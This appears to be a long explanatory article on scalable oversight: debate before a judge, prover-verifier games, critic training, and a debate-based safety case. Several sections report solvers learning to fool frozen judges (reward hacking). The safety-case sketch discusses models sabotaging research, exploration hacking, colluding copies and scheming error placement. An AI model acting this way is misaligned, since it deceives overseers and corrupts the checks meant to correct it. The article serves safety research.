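# Training AI models against critics: debate, prover-verifier games and judges rewarded for finding flaws

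## How one model is trained against another

Training a language model against a critic is a way to teach it tasks whose results are hard to check. A second model reads the first one's work and is rewarded for exposing errors or for telling right answers from wrong ones. The first model is rewarded for work that passes this check. The main versions are debate before a judge, prover-verifier games, training dedicated critics, and training a model and its critic together. Researchers group these methods under *scalable oversight*, research on how people or weaker models can supervise models more capable than themselves.

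The *solver* is the model that produces the answer. Papers also call it the prover, proposer, generator, policy or Alice. A *critic*, often called Bob, describes what is wrong with the answer or argues against it. A *verifier* outputs a score or a verdict on whether the answer is correct. The *judge* is the person or model whose decision sets the reward. It is usually weaker than the solver and usually *frozen*, meaning that training does not change its parameters.

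### Where the reward comes from

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes reinforcement learning on a language model roughly as a loop of sampling several answers to each of many questions and adjusting the model's parameters to make the good answers more probable. A good answer is one that earns a high reward. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the solver might write eight answers to one problem. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight earn 1 and six earn 0, the two get a weight of about +1.7, which makes them more probable, and the six get about −0.6, which makes them less probable. If all eight earn the same reward, every weight is zero and the solver learns nothing from that problem. Many training runs also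 subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

When a mathematics problem has a known correct answer, called the *ground truth*, a program can set the reward by comparing the solver's final answer with it. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, who helped to coin the name, recalls that it was first going to be "RL with ground truth rewards". That name was too narrow for code, because many different programs can pass the same tests without there being a single reference answer.

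When a program can't check the answers, people can judge them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, a separate *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the solver trains against the reward model's scores. One human comparison costs a dollar or more by Lambert's estimate, sometimes above ten, while a comparison by a language model costs less than a cent. Because model comparisons are so much cheaper, there is a third source, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model does the rating. The term comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, where a model compared answers using written principles.

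Lambert's rule of thumb is that data from human raters has high noise and low bias, while data from AI raters has low noise and high bias. Bias is worse for training because noise tends to average out over thousands of answers, but a systematic error rewards the solver every time its answers trigger it.

Still, there are strong reasons to use judge models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a study from Google DeepMind, think RLAIF could become a dominant way of training on tasks without ground truth, with the previous generation of models judging the next. If so, the judge will normally be weaker than the solver. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a blog post of the same title, that even coding is only partly checkable, since tests can show that a program runs but not that other people will be able to maintain it. A single attempt at a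 long task can also now reach millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than a person could read in time to supply a reward.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is computed, without doing the task better. When the errors are a judge's, it is usually called *judge hacking*. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a judge sometimes accepts wrong answers if they are fluent and end with a confidently stated total. If one of the solver's eight answers to a problem is wrong in this way, it can get the same +1.7 as a right one. The next batch then contains more answers like it, and they keep earning high rewards because nobody updates the judge.

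Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small solvers on grade-school word problems, using only a frozen judge's "Yes" or "No" as the reward. The judge received the problem and the solution, but not the true answer. In one pairing, the solver and judge each had 1.5 billion parameters. Over 150 training steps, the share of the solver's answers to fresh problems that the judge accepted rose from 78% to 99%, while the share that were correct fell from 61% to 43%. When Wang rewarded the same solver using the true answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so the training recipe could improve the solver. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy stayed flat while acceptance rose from 66% to 78%.

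Most of the wrong answers that the judge accepted were unremarkable. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The solver correctly found 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. Some exploits are cruder. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small judge gave rising scores to a solver whose output filled up with surplus brackets and new HTML tags, even though the judge had the true answer in its prompt.

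Kenton and colleagues describe this problem as worst when the judge is weaker than the solver. A judge that can work out the answer itself can check the solver's answer against its own, but one that can't has to rely on plausibility, and the solver can learn to make its answers plausible. Wang tested this account against a simpler one, in which only the judge's own quality matters. Across twelve pairings, the judges that best separated right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled least by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69), while the gap in ability between judge and solver showed no clear correlation with the outcome. But twelve pairings are too few to distinguish the two accounts, and in eleven of them the judge was at least as large as the solver, so the test barely covered the case that worries Kenton and colleagues.

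Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something else in the training process prevents this. If so, a better judge might only delay the problem. Adding a critic is one possible way to prevent it.

### Counting the judge's errors

A judge can err by passing a wrong answer (*false acceptance*) or failing a correct one (*false rejection*). Suppose that 60 of a solver's 100 answers are correct, and that training changes which answers it writes but not how many are correct.

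| | Before the solver exploits the judge | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 60) | 54 | 57 |
| Correct answers rejected | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | 12 | 30 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 28 | 10 |
| Reward (share accepted) | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Of the 21 additional answers accepted, 18 are wrong, so the reward alone makes the solver's improvement look much larger than it is.

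The last row is the measure that Kenton and colleagues use to detect reward hacking. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers accepted, TN wrong answers rejected, FP wrong answers accepted, and FN correct answers rejected. The first column gives (54 × 28 − 12 × 6) / √(66 × 60 × 40 × 34), or 1440 / 2321, about 0.62. The second gives 480 / 1648, about 0.29. A value of 1 means that every verdict is right, and 0 means that the verdicts carry no information about correctness. Plain accuracy is a poorer guide, because a judge that accepted all 100 answers would be right 60 times without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Its MCC would be 0 by convention.

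False acceptances do more damage in training than false rejections. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a false acceptance teaches the solver that flawed reasoning is fine, whereas a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer. I think false rejections still matter, though, because a judge that rejected everything would leave the solver with nothing to learn from.

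The theory of proofs has a second pair of terms, defined from the solver's side. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts correct answers that are properly argued, and *soundness* means that no argument can get it to accept a wrong answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, an OpenAI study, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapt both terms to language models. Completeness requires a helpful solver to answer every problem correctly and the verifier to accept all of those answers. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong answer that any solver of the same model class could produce. Neural networks meet neither condition exactly, so Kirchner and colleagues settle for a verifier that accepts helpful solutions at a high rate and rarely accepts wrong ones under a limited set of attacks.

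In the example above, the judge's acceptance of correct answers rises from 90% to 95%, while its rejection of wrong ones drops from 70% to 25%. Even the 70% covered only the wrong answers that one solver wrote before training, so it didn't measure soundness in the strict sense. Soundness depends on how the judge handles the most convincing wrong answers any such solver could write.

### The premise: checking can be easier than solving

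A critic or verifier is useful only if criticising or checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Kirchner and colleagues call this assumption the central hypothesis behind many methods of scalable oversight.

The idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one comes largely from computer science. Finding numbers that satisfy a set of equations may take a long search, but checking them by substitution is quick. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends this idea to chains of reasoning. Each possible intermediate conclusion can be drawn as a point, with an arrow from one point to another wherever the second follows from the first. The solver has to find a path from the premises to the conclusion, while the checker only has to test each arrow on the proposed path.

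The intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from problems whose solutions are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder. For example, it is trivial to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Checking is harder still against an adversarial solver, which succeeds if the verifier accepts even one wrong answer.

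Many designs include a critic instead of relying only on a better judge, because confirming a flaw is often easier than finding one. It is very hard to establish that a large program has no security hole, but once somebody has pointed to a particular hole, it is often easy to confirm by running the attack. With a critic, the strong model searches for the flaw and the weak judge only has to confirm it. This doesn't work when a flaw remains hard to confirm even after the critic has named it. Kenton and colleagues raise a related difficulty in their own set-up, where the judge rules on the final answer and not on the reasoning. A faulty step does not prove the answer wrong, so a judge that learns of one may still have to solve the problem itself.

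Whether the premise holds therefore has to be tested task by task. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three versions of the gap between checking and producing. The computational version concerns equations and proofs, the aesthetic version is being able to recognise fine prose but not write it, and the factual version is the difference between recognising a name and recalling it. To study the factual version, they trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. After each pass through the data, they tested whether a model could state the fact and whether it could recognise it. Recognition came first in every model family. The gap then usually closed as both abilities reached their ceiling, and it opened again when training moved on to unrelated facts. When the researchers changed a fact, the models stated the new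 answer but still accepted the old one, so being better at checking did not make them reliable at it.

Training a model to solve problems does little to improve its ability to check solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to produce solutions became barely better at judging them, and some became worse. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used GPT-4o as a fixed verifier and found that checking helped solvers of weak to medium strength the most. This is a concern for methods meant to supervise strong solvers, though the result comes from one verifier that was not trained to verify. Direct tests of whether critics find the errors that solvers actually make are more relevant to the premise than any of these results.

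### Four designs

The designs differ in what each player's reward depends on, and above all in whether anyone needs to know the right answer during training.

| Design | Who is rewarded for what | Who needs ground truth | Who is updated | What is kept at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Solver: the judge accepts its answer. Critic: the judge rejects it | Nobody; researchers use it only for measurement | Solver and critic; the judge stays frozen | The solver's first answer, without the critic |
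| Prover-verifier game | Verifier: predicting correctness. Helpful solver: correct, convincing answers. "Sneaky" solver: wrong, convincing answers | Verifier and both solver roles | Verifier and solver, in alternating rounds | The helpful solver; the verifier is also usable |
| Critic trained on labels | Critic: a verdict that matches the truth, or leading the judge to the true verdict | Critic | Critic only; the solver stays frozen | The critic, as a checker of other models' work |
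| Solver and critic trained together | Solver: correct answers, or answers the critic passes. Critic: sound verdicts or useful critiques of the solver's current answers | Varies; often both | Both | Usually the solver, sometimes both |

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is the design that can work without labels. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, one model plays both sides under different prompts. The judge votes eight times on each debate. If six votes go to the solver, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The rewards don't depend on ground truth, which makes debate attractive for tasks that have none, but the judge's errors directly affect both rewards. The critic can therefore be rewarded for a *spurious critique*, one that reports a flaw that does not exist or does not matter.

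Brown-Cohen and Kenton tolerate a good deal of misleading criticism. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues the case whatever the facts, and they consider the protocol to be working correctly even when the critic lies, as long as the solver's first answer is right. Developers discard the critic after training anyway. The same tolerance would make no sense for a critic trained on labels, because developers train that critic in order to use its critiques.

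Designs that use labels in training don't rely on a fallible judge for the reward, but they limit training to problems with known answers. How widely useful they are depends on whether the skill carries over to other problems. Joint training addresses a different weakness, which is that a solver can keep exploiting the same flaws in a fixed reward model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Cooper, which updates the solver and its reward model together, so an exploit that works before an update may not work after it.

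### Discussion among models at answer time

"Debate" can also mean multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and often choose a final answer by majority vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this from debate before a judge, where the participants address a third party who decides which claim is correct. In multi-agent debate, no model is rewarded for exposing an error, and the outcome doesn't change any model's parameters. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Jie Huang and colleagues that, on reasoning tasks, multi-agent debate does no better than a majority vote over the same number of answers.

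Models can debate before a judge at answer time, without any training, and many experiments take this form because it is cheaper. They measure whether a critic makes the judge's verdicts more accurate, which is a precondition for using those verdicts as rewards. They cannot show what happens after a solver and a critic have adapted to the judge over thousands of training steps. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also favor beginning with training because two already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, whereas training that starts from models without that tendency can reward each for beating the other.

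## The rules of debate and the argument that truth wins

In the OpenAI paper *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) claimed that when two models argue in front of a human judge, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The case for debate rests on this claim, which they supported with a theorem about idealised players and a small experiment with images. They left open whether it holds for people judging arguments in ordinary language.

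### The moves of the game

In each round, two debaters, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and may be told that the winner is "the agent who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's by the same amount.

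The same model can play both sides, so it always faces an equally strong opponent. Neither debater has to lie in this version, because Alice and Bob choose their own answers and may choose the same one. But in the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, the critic always has to argue against the solver's answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. A judge who hears only this can't tell whether there is a better place, but Bob needs to name just one, and he says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. Stopping as soon as the judge felt sure could be too early, because a judge who had forgotten about passports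 might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first move.

The debate leaves out much that matters to the choice, such as Bali's beaches or the mildness of an Alaskan summer. The full case for any answer is a tree, in which each claim has several possible objections and each objection several possible replies. With ten options at every turn, a debate of six turns could go a million different ways, and the judge sees only one of them. That can be enough if both debaters pick their best move every time. If Bob attacks Alice's answer at its weakest point and fails, the judge has reason to think that his other attacks would have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this to the game of Go. The best first move depends on every possible continuation, but a single game between two strong players is evidence about which move is best, and a novice can count the score at the end.

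Keeping a debate to one path requires some harsh rules. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she should lose, since Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debater who makes several points should also lose if the opponent refutes any one of them. Irving and colleagues worry that people will find this second rule unnatural. A judge may still believe Bob's most moving argument after Alice shows that another of his arguments was misleading.

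### Two small formulas

When the judge is a computer program, we can show exactly why one path can be enough. For example, Alice asserts that there is an *x* such that for every *y*, "*x* or *y*" is true, where *x* and *y* can each be true or false. Bob denies it. Alice picks a value for *x*, then Bob picks a value for *y*. The judge works out "*x* or *y*" for those values, and Alice wins if the result is true.

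Alice sets *x* to true. Bob has no good reply, because "true or true" and "true or false" are both true. Alice wins, as she should, and the judge has evaluated only one of the four combinations of values.

If the formula is instead "exactly one of *x* and *y* is true", Bob wins by giving *y* the same value Alice gave *x*, which makes the formula false. This is the right result, since no value of *x* makes the formula true for every *y*. The judge has again evaluated one line.

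The line that the judge sees in the second game shows only that one choice of *x* failed against one reply. It counts as evidence against the whole statement only because Alice would have chosen a better *x* if there had been one. If Alice blunders in the first game and sets *x* to false, Bob sets *y* to false, and the judge correctly evaluates "false or false" but rejects a true statement.

The same game works for longer formulas in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. With 100 true-or-false variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of values, but the judge still evaluates only one.

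Computer scientists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, which is the usual standard for a practical computation. A judge limited to polynomial time and working alone can solve problems in the class P. If one model can propose a solution for the judge to check, the pair can solve problems in NP. Adding an opponent who replies once, as in the two small games, extends this to the next level of problems, and each further reply adds another level. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

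Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many moves gives the right answer. The proof is short. Every problem in PSPACE was already known to be expressible as a long alternating formula like the ones above, and debate is a way of evaluating such formulas.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a judge could settle a dispute by checking only a small part of the work. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice says 26. The rules require her to say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 15 below 50 and 10 from 50 to 99, and hers must add up to 26, so at least one is false. If she claims 15 and 11, Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to divide her 11 between 50–74 and 75–99, where at least one figure must again be false. After six such splits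 the dispute can come down to whether 91 is prime, and the judge finds that it is 7 × 13. The judge has checked a few additions and tested one number. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, about *n* splits are enough. If Alice tells the truth from the start, Bob has no false figure to challenge.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes optimal play, which in the second small game means that Bob never misses the matching value. It doesn't limit the computation players may use to find their moves. It also assumes that the judge makes no error on the line that reaches the end, since a judge who misread "true or false" would reverse the verdict. And it lets the judge be chosen to suit the problem, whereas a human judge has fixed abilities and prejudices. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE.

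*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the assumption about computation. It gives protocols in which the player arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff even when its own running time is limited. But when both players are limited, an argument may contain a flaw that neither can find. The theorem also gives little information about which strategies learning players would settle on. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticises the 2018 paper for mentioning the zero-sum game without formalising or analysing it.

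The assumption about the judge is harder to relax mathematically. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call *belief bias*. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Since each debate follows a single path, Bob may have no room to establish that premise. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or finding out which questions people judge badly and avoiding those questions.

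Some reasoning also fits poorly into a chain of claims and counterclaims. Many conclusions, for example, rest on a lot of weak evidence taken together. Alice can summarise the evidence and Bob can challenge any item, but this works neatly only if the items combine in a simple way, such as adding up. Otherwise, it is unclear what the judge should conclude if Bob refutes one weak item and leaves forty others unchallenged.

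### The 2018 experiment with images

Language models in 2018 couldn't hold a serious debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea with pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed, one at a time. The debaters' extra information stood in for an ability to reason better than the judge.

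The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debates, one player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had to announce in advance. They took turns revealing pixels, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits it found more likely. The honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures with six pixels and on 85.2% with four. The scoring favoured the liar, because the researchers played each picture against all nine possible lies and counted it as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

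The comparison with random pixels also favors debate in another way, because the judge in these debates chose between only two digits, while a judge looking at random pixels had to choose among ten. The researchers also ran a version in which the liar did not name a digit and won whenever the judge's best guess among all ten was wrong. The honest player then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This is a fairer comparison, and debate still improves on random pixels by 15 and 11.5 percentage points respectively.

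Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because players could reveal only pixels with ink on them. To refute an 8, an honest player would often want to show an empty spot where an 8 has a stroke, which the rules didn't allow.

The players in this experiment were search programs, not models trained to debate. Before each move, they tried out 10,000 continuations and scored them with the actual judge. This produced the strong play that the theorem requires, but it didn't show whether training would produce it too. The players also couldn't make false statements about the pixels they revealed.

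In a second game, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and tell a judge what is in it. They can lie in what they say, but each may also reveal one real pixel. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he lets the claim pass, the judge can take it as true. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post about the paper, reports that the honest player tended to win when staff played informally. They usually had to limit how quickly the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a chance. Later experiments have given mixed results on whether models that argue in language behave the same way.

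### How little the judge has to read

A single line of argument can still be very long, and a human judge has limited time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of the argument the judge needs to read. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, across the question and transcript, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays well.

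The main tool is *cross-examination*. Suppose a logic circuit computes the answer to a question. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her final answer is wrong, at least one output she wrote doesn't follow from its gate's inputs, and Bob points to that gate. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ *s* bits for a circuit of *s* gates, and three more bits for the gate's two inputs and the output Alice claims. The total is log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of 2²⁰ (a little over a million) gates.

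Brown-Cohen and colleagues then turn the same method on the judge. In any debate that a polynomial-time judge can decide, Alice can write out the whole computation by which the judge would reach a verdict, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. The judge need only check that one place. It follows that for every problem in PSPACE the number of bits to read grows only with the logarithm of the length of the question. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows some precomputed help for each length of question.)

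It is hard to do much better. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each based on the ones before, could read no more than 2ᵏ different places in total, depending on the values of those bits. So if the answer depends on every one of a million bits in the question, the judge has to read at least 20. Letting the judge pick places at random doesn't help in the cases of most interest.

However, a judge who reads only 23 bits may still need much longer than a few seconds. The transcript in the circuit protocol is as long as the whole computation, and its length adds no work for the judge only because Bob, who has unlimited computing power, always knows where to point. Each check is also easy because it concerns a gate with a fixed rule. A person ruling on one disputed step in a research project might need a week to understand what the step means, and debate query complexity doesn't count that time.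 If a verdict depends on one check, it is also wrong whenever the judge gets that check wrong.

### A safety case built on debate

To use debate on a real system, a developer would need reasons to think that the theorem roughly holds for a trained model and a human judge. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe what those reasons would have to be in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Most of them, including Irving, worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

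The setting is an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research. The danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by inventing results. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the operators reset the datacentre. The argument has four premises:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
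2. A model that plays the game well is honest, apart from a small share of errors.
3. The share of errors stays small during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

"Honest" here means only that the model's answers are correct.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases in general. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers have tended to present one after development to justify deploying the system. This objection applies less to the debate sketch than to most safety cases, because the sketch prescribes how to train the model.

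Playing well means that the two debaters are close to a *global equilibrium*, where neither could gain much by switching to any other way of playing. A developer can see that rewards have stopped rising, but this shows only that small changes no longer help. In 2018, Irving and colleagues described one way that training could cycle. Both debaters become honest, and they lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer meet any. Then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

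Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain moves so that training can't reinforce them. Bob might know a decisive counterargument but never use it because he doesn't want people to learn of it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model tries, so his training would seem to have converged even though he could play better.

Buhl and colleagues reply that a developer must obtain *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. They admit that nobody knows how to get these and call this a major gap. One idea is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob. If Bob can't lower her reward much, that is some evidence that she wasn't passing up large rewards. The evidence is weaker if Bob is a copy of the same model and avoids the same arguments. Buhl and colleagues are still hopeful, because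 looking for missed rewards is a better-defined task than looking for bad intentions.

Nobody can compare the model's answers with the truth, so Buhl and colleagues argue indirectly that good play leads to honesty. They imagine a computation, far too large to run, that follows every argument and counterargument to its end and has a simulated human judge rule on each one. They assume that this would nearly always find the truth, and that a well-played debate gives nearly the same result with much less work. The second assumption fails if debaters can win with arguments whose flaw neither side can locate. The sketch relies on a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, to prevent that. It also needs *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities given to individual claims don't change the conclusion. When that condition fails, the protocol returns no answer, which is safe but not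 useful.

The objection from 2018 still applies to the judge, because the model being trained can learn to exploit any bias that people share. Each ruling also concerns only one part of the argument, so the judge might miss a false conclusion that depends on Alice using a word in different senses in different parts. And since people can't judge every debate, another model has to imitate them, and it might deliberately misrepresent their judgment to help the model being trained.

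Buhl and colleagues address the worry about bias by restricting the questions to technical ones without value judgments, where they expect less bias. They would measure human judges on mathematics and other questions with known answers, but they concede that good results there may not carry over. Debaters might also be allowed to block questions that people are likely to get wrong. A developer could test whether the imitation judge is capable of scheming at all, though it is unclear whether such a test would reassure anyone about a very capable judge. This premise, along with the first, looks like the weakest of the four, because the sketch mostly offers ways to look for a judge's systematic flaws in advance.

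Even a model that was honest in training might behave differently afterwards, either because it meets unfamiliar tasks or because it had only pretended to comply. OpenAI noted in 2018 that debate provides a training signal but doesn't guarantee that a model will behave the same way in new circumstances. The sketch proposes that developers keep using debate after the initial training. The model's every answer and action in the datacentre would be debated, and the developer would retrain it on the results at regular intervals. As an extra check on the finished paper, a separately trained version of the model would debate it several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time.

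Retraining corrects a model only after it has erred, so the last premise has to be that the damage done before then is tolerable. The main objection is that a scheming model might save its errors for places where the judge can't catch them, and make them work together. Buhl and colleagues accept this possibility, assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, and try to show that sabotage needs more bad actions than the model can take in one run. For example, if the model takes 10,000 actions per run and errs on 0.1% of them, it takes about 10 bad actions, and a plot that needed 100 would fail. An average error rate isn't enough to show this, because the same average could mean that one run in a thousand goes wrong from start to finish. The developer also needs to know how the error rate varies between runs, and the sketch does require a probability distribution.

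Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop a plot from continuing across runs. The sketch leaves two other problems open. Copies of one model might act together without communicating, because they reason alike. A paper could also mislead through a series of true but slanted statements that no single debate would catch.

The last premise is false by definition where one or two bad actions could be disastrous, and retraining would come too late to support the premise before it. Buhl and colleagues hope that a model could instead propose many actions and debate them before carrying any out. They say their argument isn't strong with current techniques, even for the low-stakes setting.

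People who have thought about this for years disagree on whether better techniques will be enough for systems far beyond human ability. In August 2026 Irving, by then chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, debated the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference. gustaf (2026) wrote up the exchange in *Transcript*. Each man began by naming beliefs the other might reject, and the other raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Irving signalled strong disagreement when Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman AI was probably beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them.

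## Arguments whose flaw neither side can locate

A debater may know that an opponent's conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake in the argument. Researchers call such an argument an *obfuscated argument*. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described the problem after running debates between people about physics questions. As far as they could tell, for every question they had studied, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for the wrong answer.

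### Debates between people

The judges in these debates had passed a short test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Barnes and Christiano first changed the rules to stop cruder tricks. Some dishonest debaters evaded questions, so the new rules required both sides to make explicit claims and argue about one of them in the next round. Others used a word ambiguously and chose its meaning later, so the rules let the opponent question one of that debater's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to the point where the word was used.

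These rules did not stop a subtler method. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies their answer, then support both points with more subclaims of the same sort. After many repetitions, their argument usually contains several false assumptions, enough to support a false answer. Neither debater knows which assumptions are false.

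Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would distinguish these arguments from honest ones. Both kinds were long, and a single error could ruin either. Two honest arguments had around 30 claims each, even with less than half of the detail filled in. In the most detailed claims, the two sides disagreed by at most a few percentage points, such as 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. An honest expert might sense from experience that the opponent's approach was bad, but couldn't turn that feeling into steps a layperson could check.

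This evidence consists of worked examples, so it does not measure how often the method succeeds. Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. They were also less sure that the method mattered in free-form debates, where a liar has easier tricks.

### One false subclaim in a thousand

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 1,000 subclaims. Her claim follows if all of them are true, but exactly one is false. Bob has other evidence that her claim is false, but every subclaim looks equally plausible to him. He can challenge only one, and the judge will rule on it correctly. If he picks at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the false subclaim, and otherwise Alice wins.

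If the judge sided with Bob whenever he said there must be a mistake somewhere, Bob could defeat any long argument for a true claim by saying so.

A construction that Barnes and Christiano borrow from formal logic shows how similar the true and false cases can be. To support a claim X, Alice takes a statement Y that neither debater can settle, and asserts:

- If Y, then X.
- If "if Y, then X" is true, then X.

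Alice's two statements, "if Y, then X" and "if not Y, then X", together imply X. In logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if X is true, both statements are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and Y determines which. Alice can split each statement again in the same way, using a new unsettled statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 subclaims. All of them are true if X is true, and only one is false if X is false.

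Even occasional errors by the judge make the two cases harder to tell apart. If the judge gets 1% of rulings wrong, Alice loses about 1.0% of debates when all 1,000 subclaims are true and about 1.1% when one is false. Distinguishing these rates reliably would take tens of thousands of debates.

The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, so that Bob always finds the false subclaim. Without that assumption, a judge who sees Bob's challenge fail learns little about the other 999 subclaims, because Bob didn't know which challenge was his best. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that strong models would understand a problem well enough to go straight to the weak part of an argument, but they now consider that hope "overly optimistic".

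Sometimes the honest side can explain why a failure to find the flaw means little. For example, Alice might claim that a 2,048-bit number is prime because it has no factors below some point and none above it. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but he would have to find a factor to say which half of her argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because Bob could point out that finding factors is extremely hard, whereas checking the proof behind his test is fairly easy. In the physics debates, such a difference in difficulty was much harder to find in a form the judge could understand.

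They concluded that debate between limited players is reliable only for arguments that are short enough for the debaters to check in full, or robust enough that a false conclusion would require many false subclaims. Later protocols use one or the other condition.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* covers arguments short enough to write out. It uses cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step in a form that a person could check, and the judge rules only on the step that Bob disputes. Bob can locate the flaw because he can check each step by predicting what a person would say about it.

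If the task takes T steps, the honest player needs only slightly more work, on the order of T log T. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The honest player also beats a liar with unlimited computing power, because it checks every step and will find any wrong one.

The same paper extends the protocol to questions people disagree about. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods. She predicts that 75% of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob disputes her prediction, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

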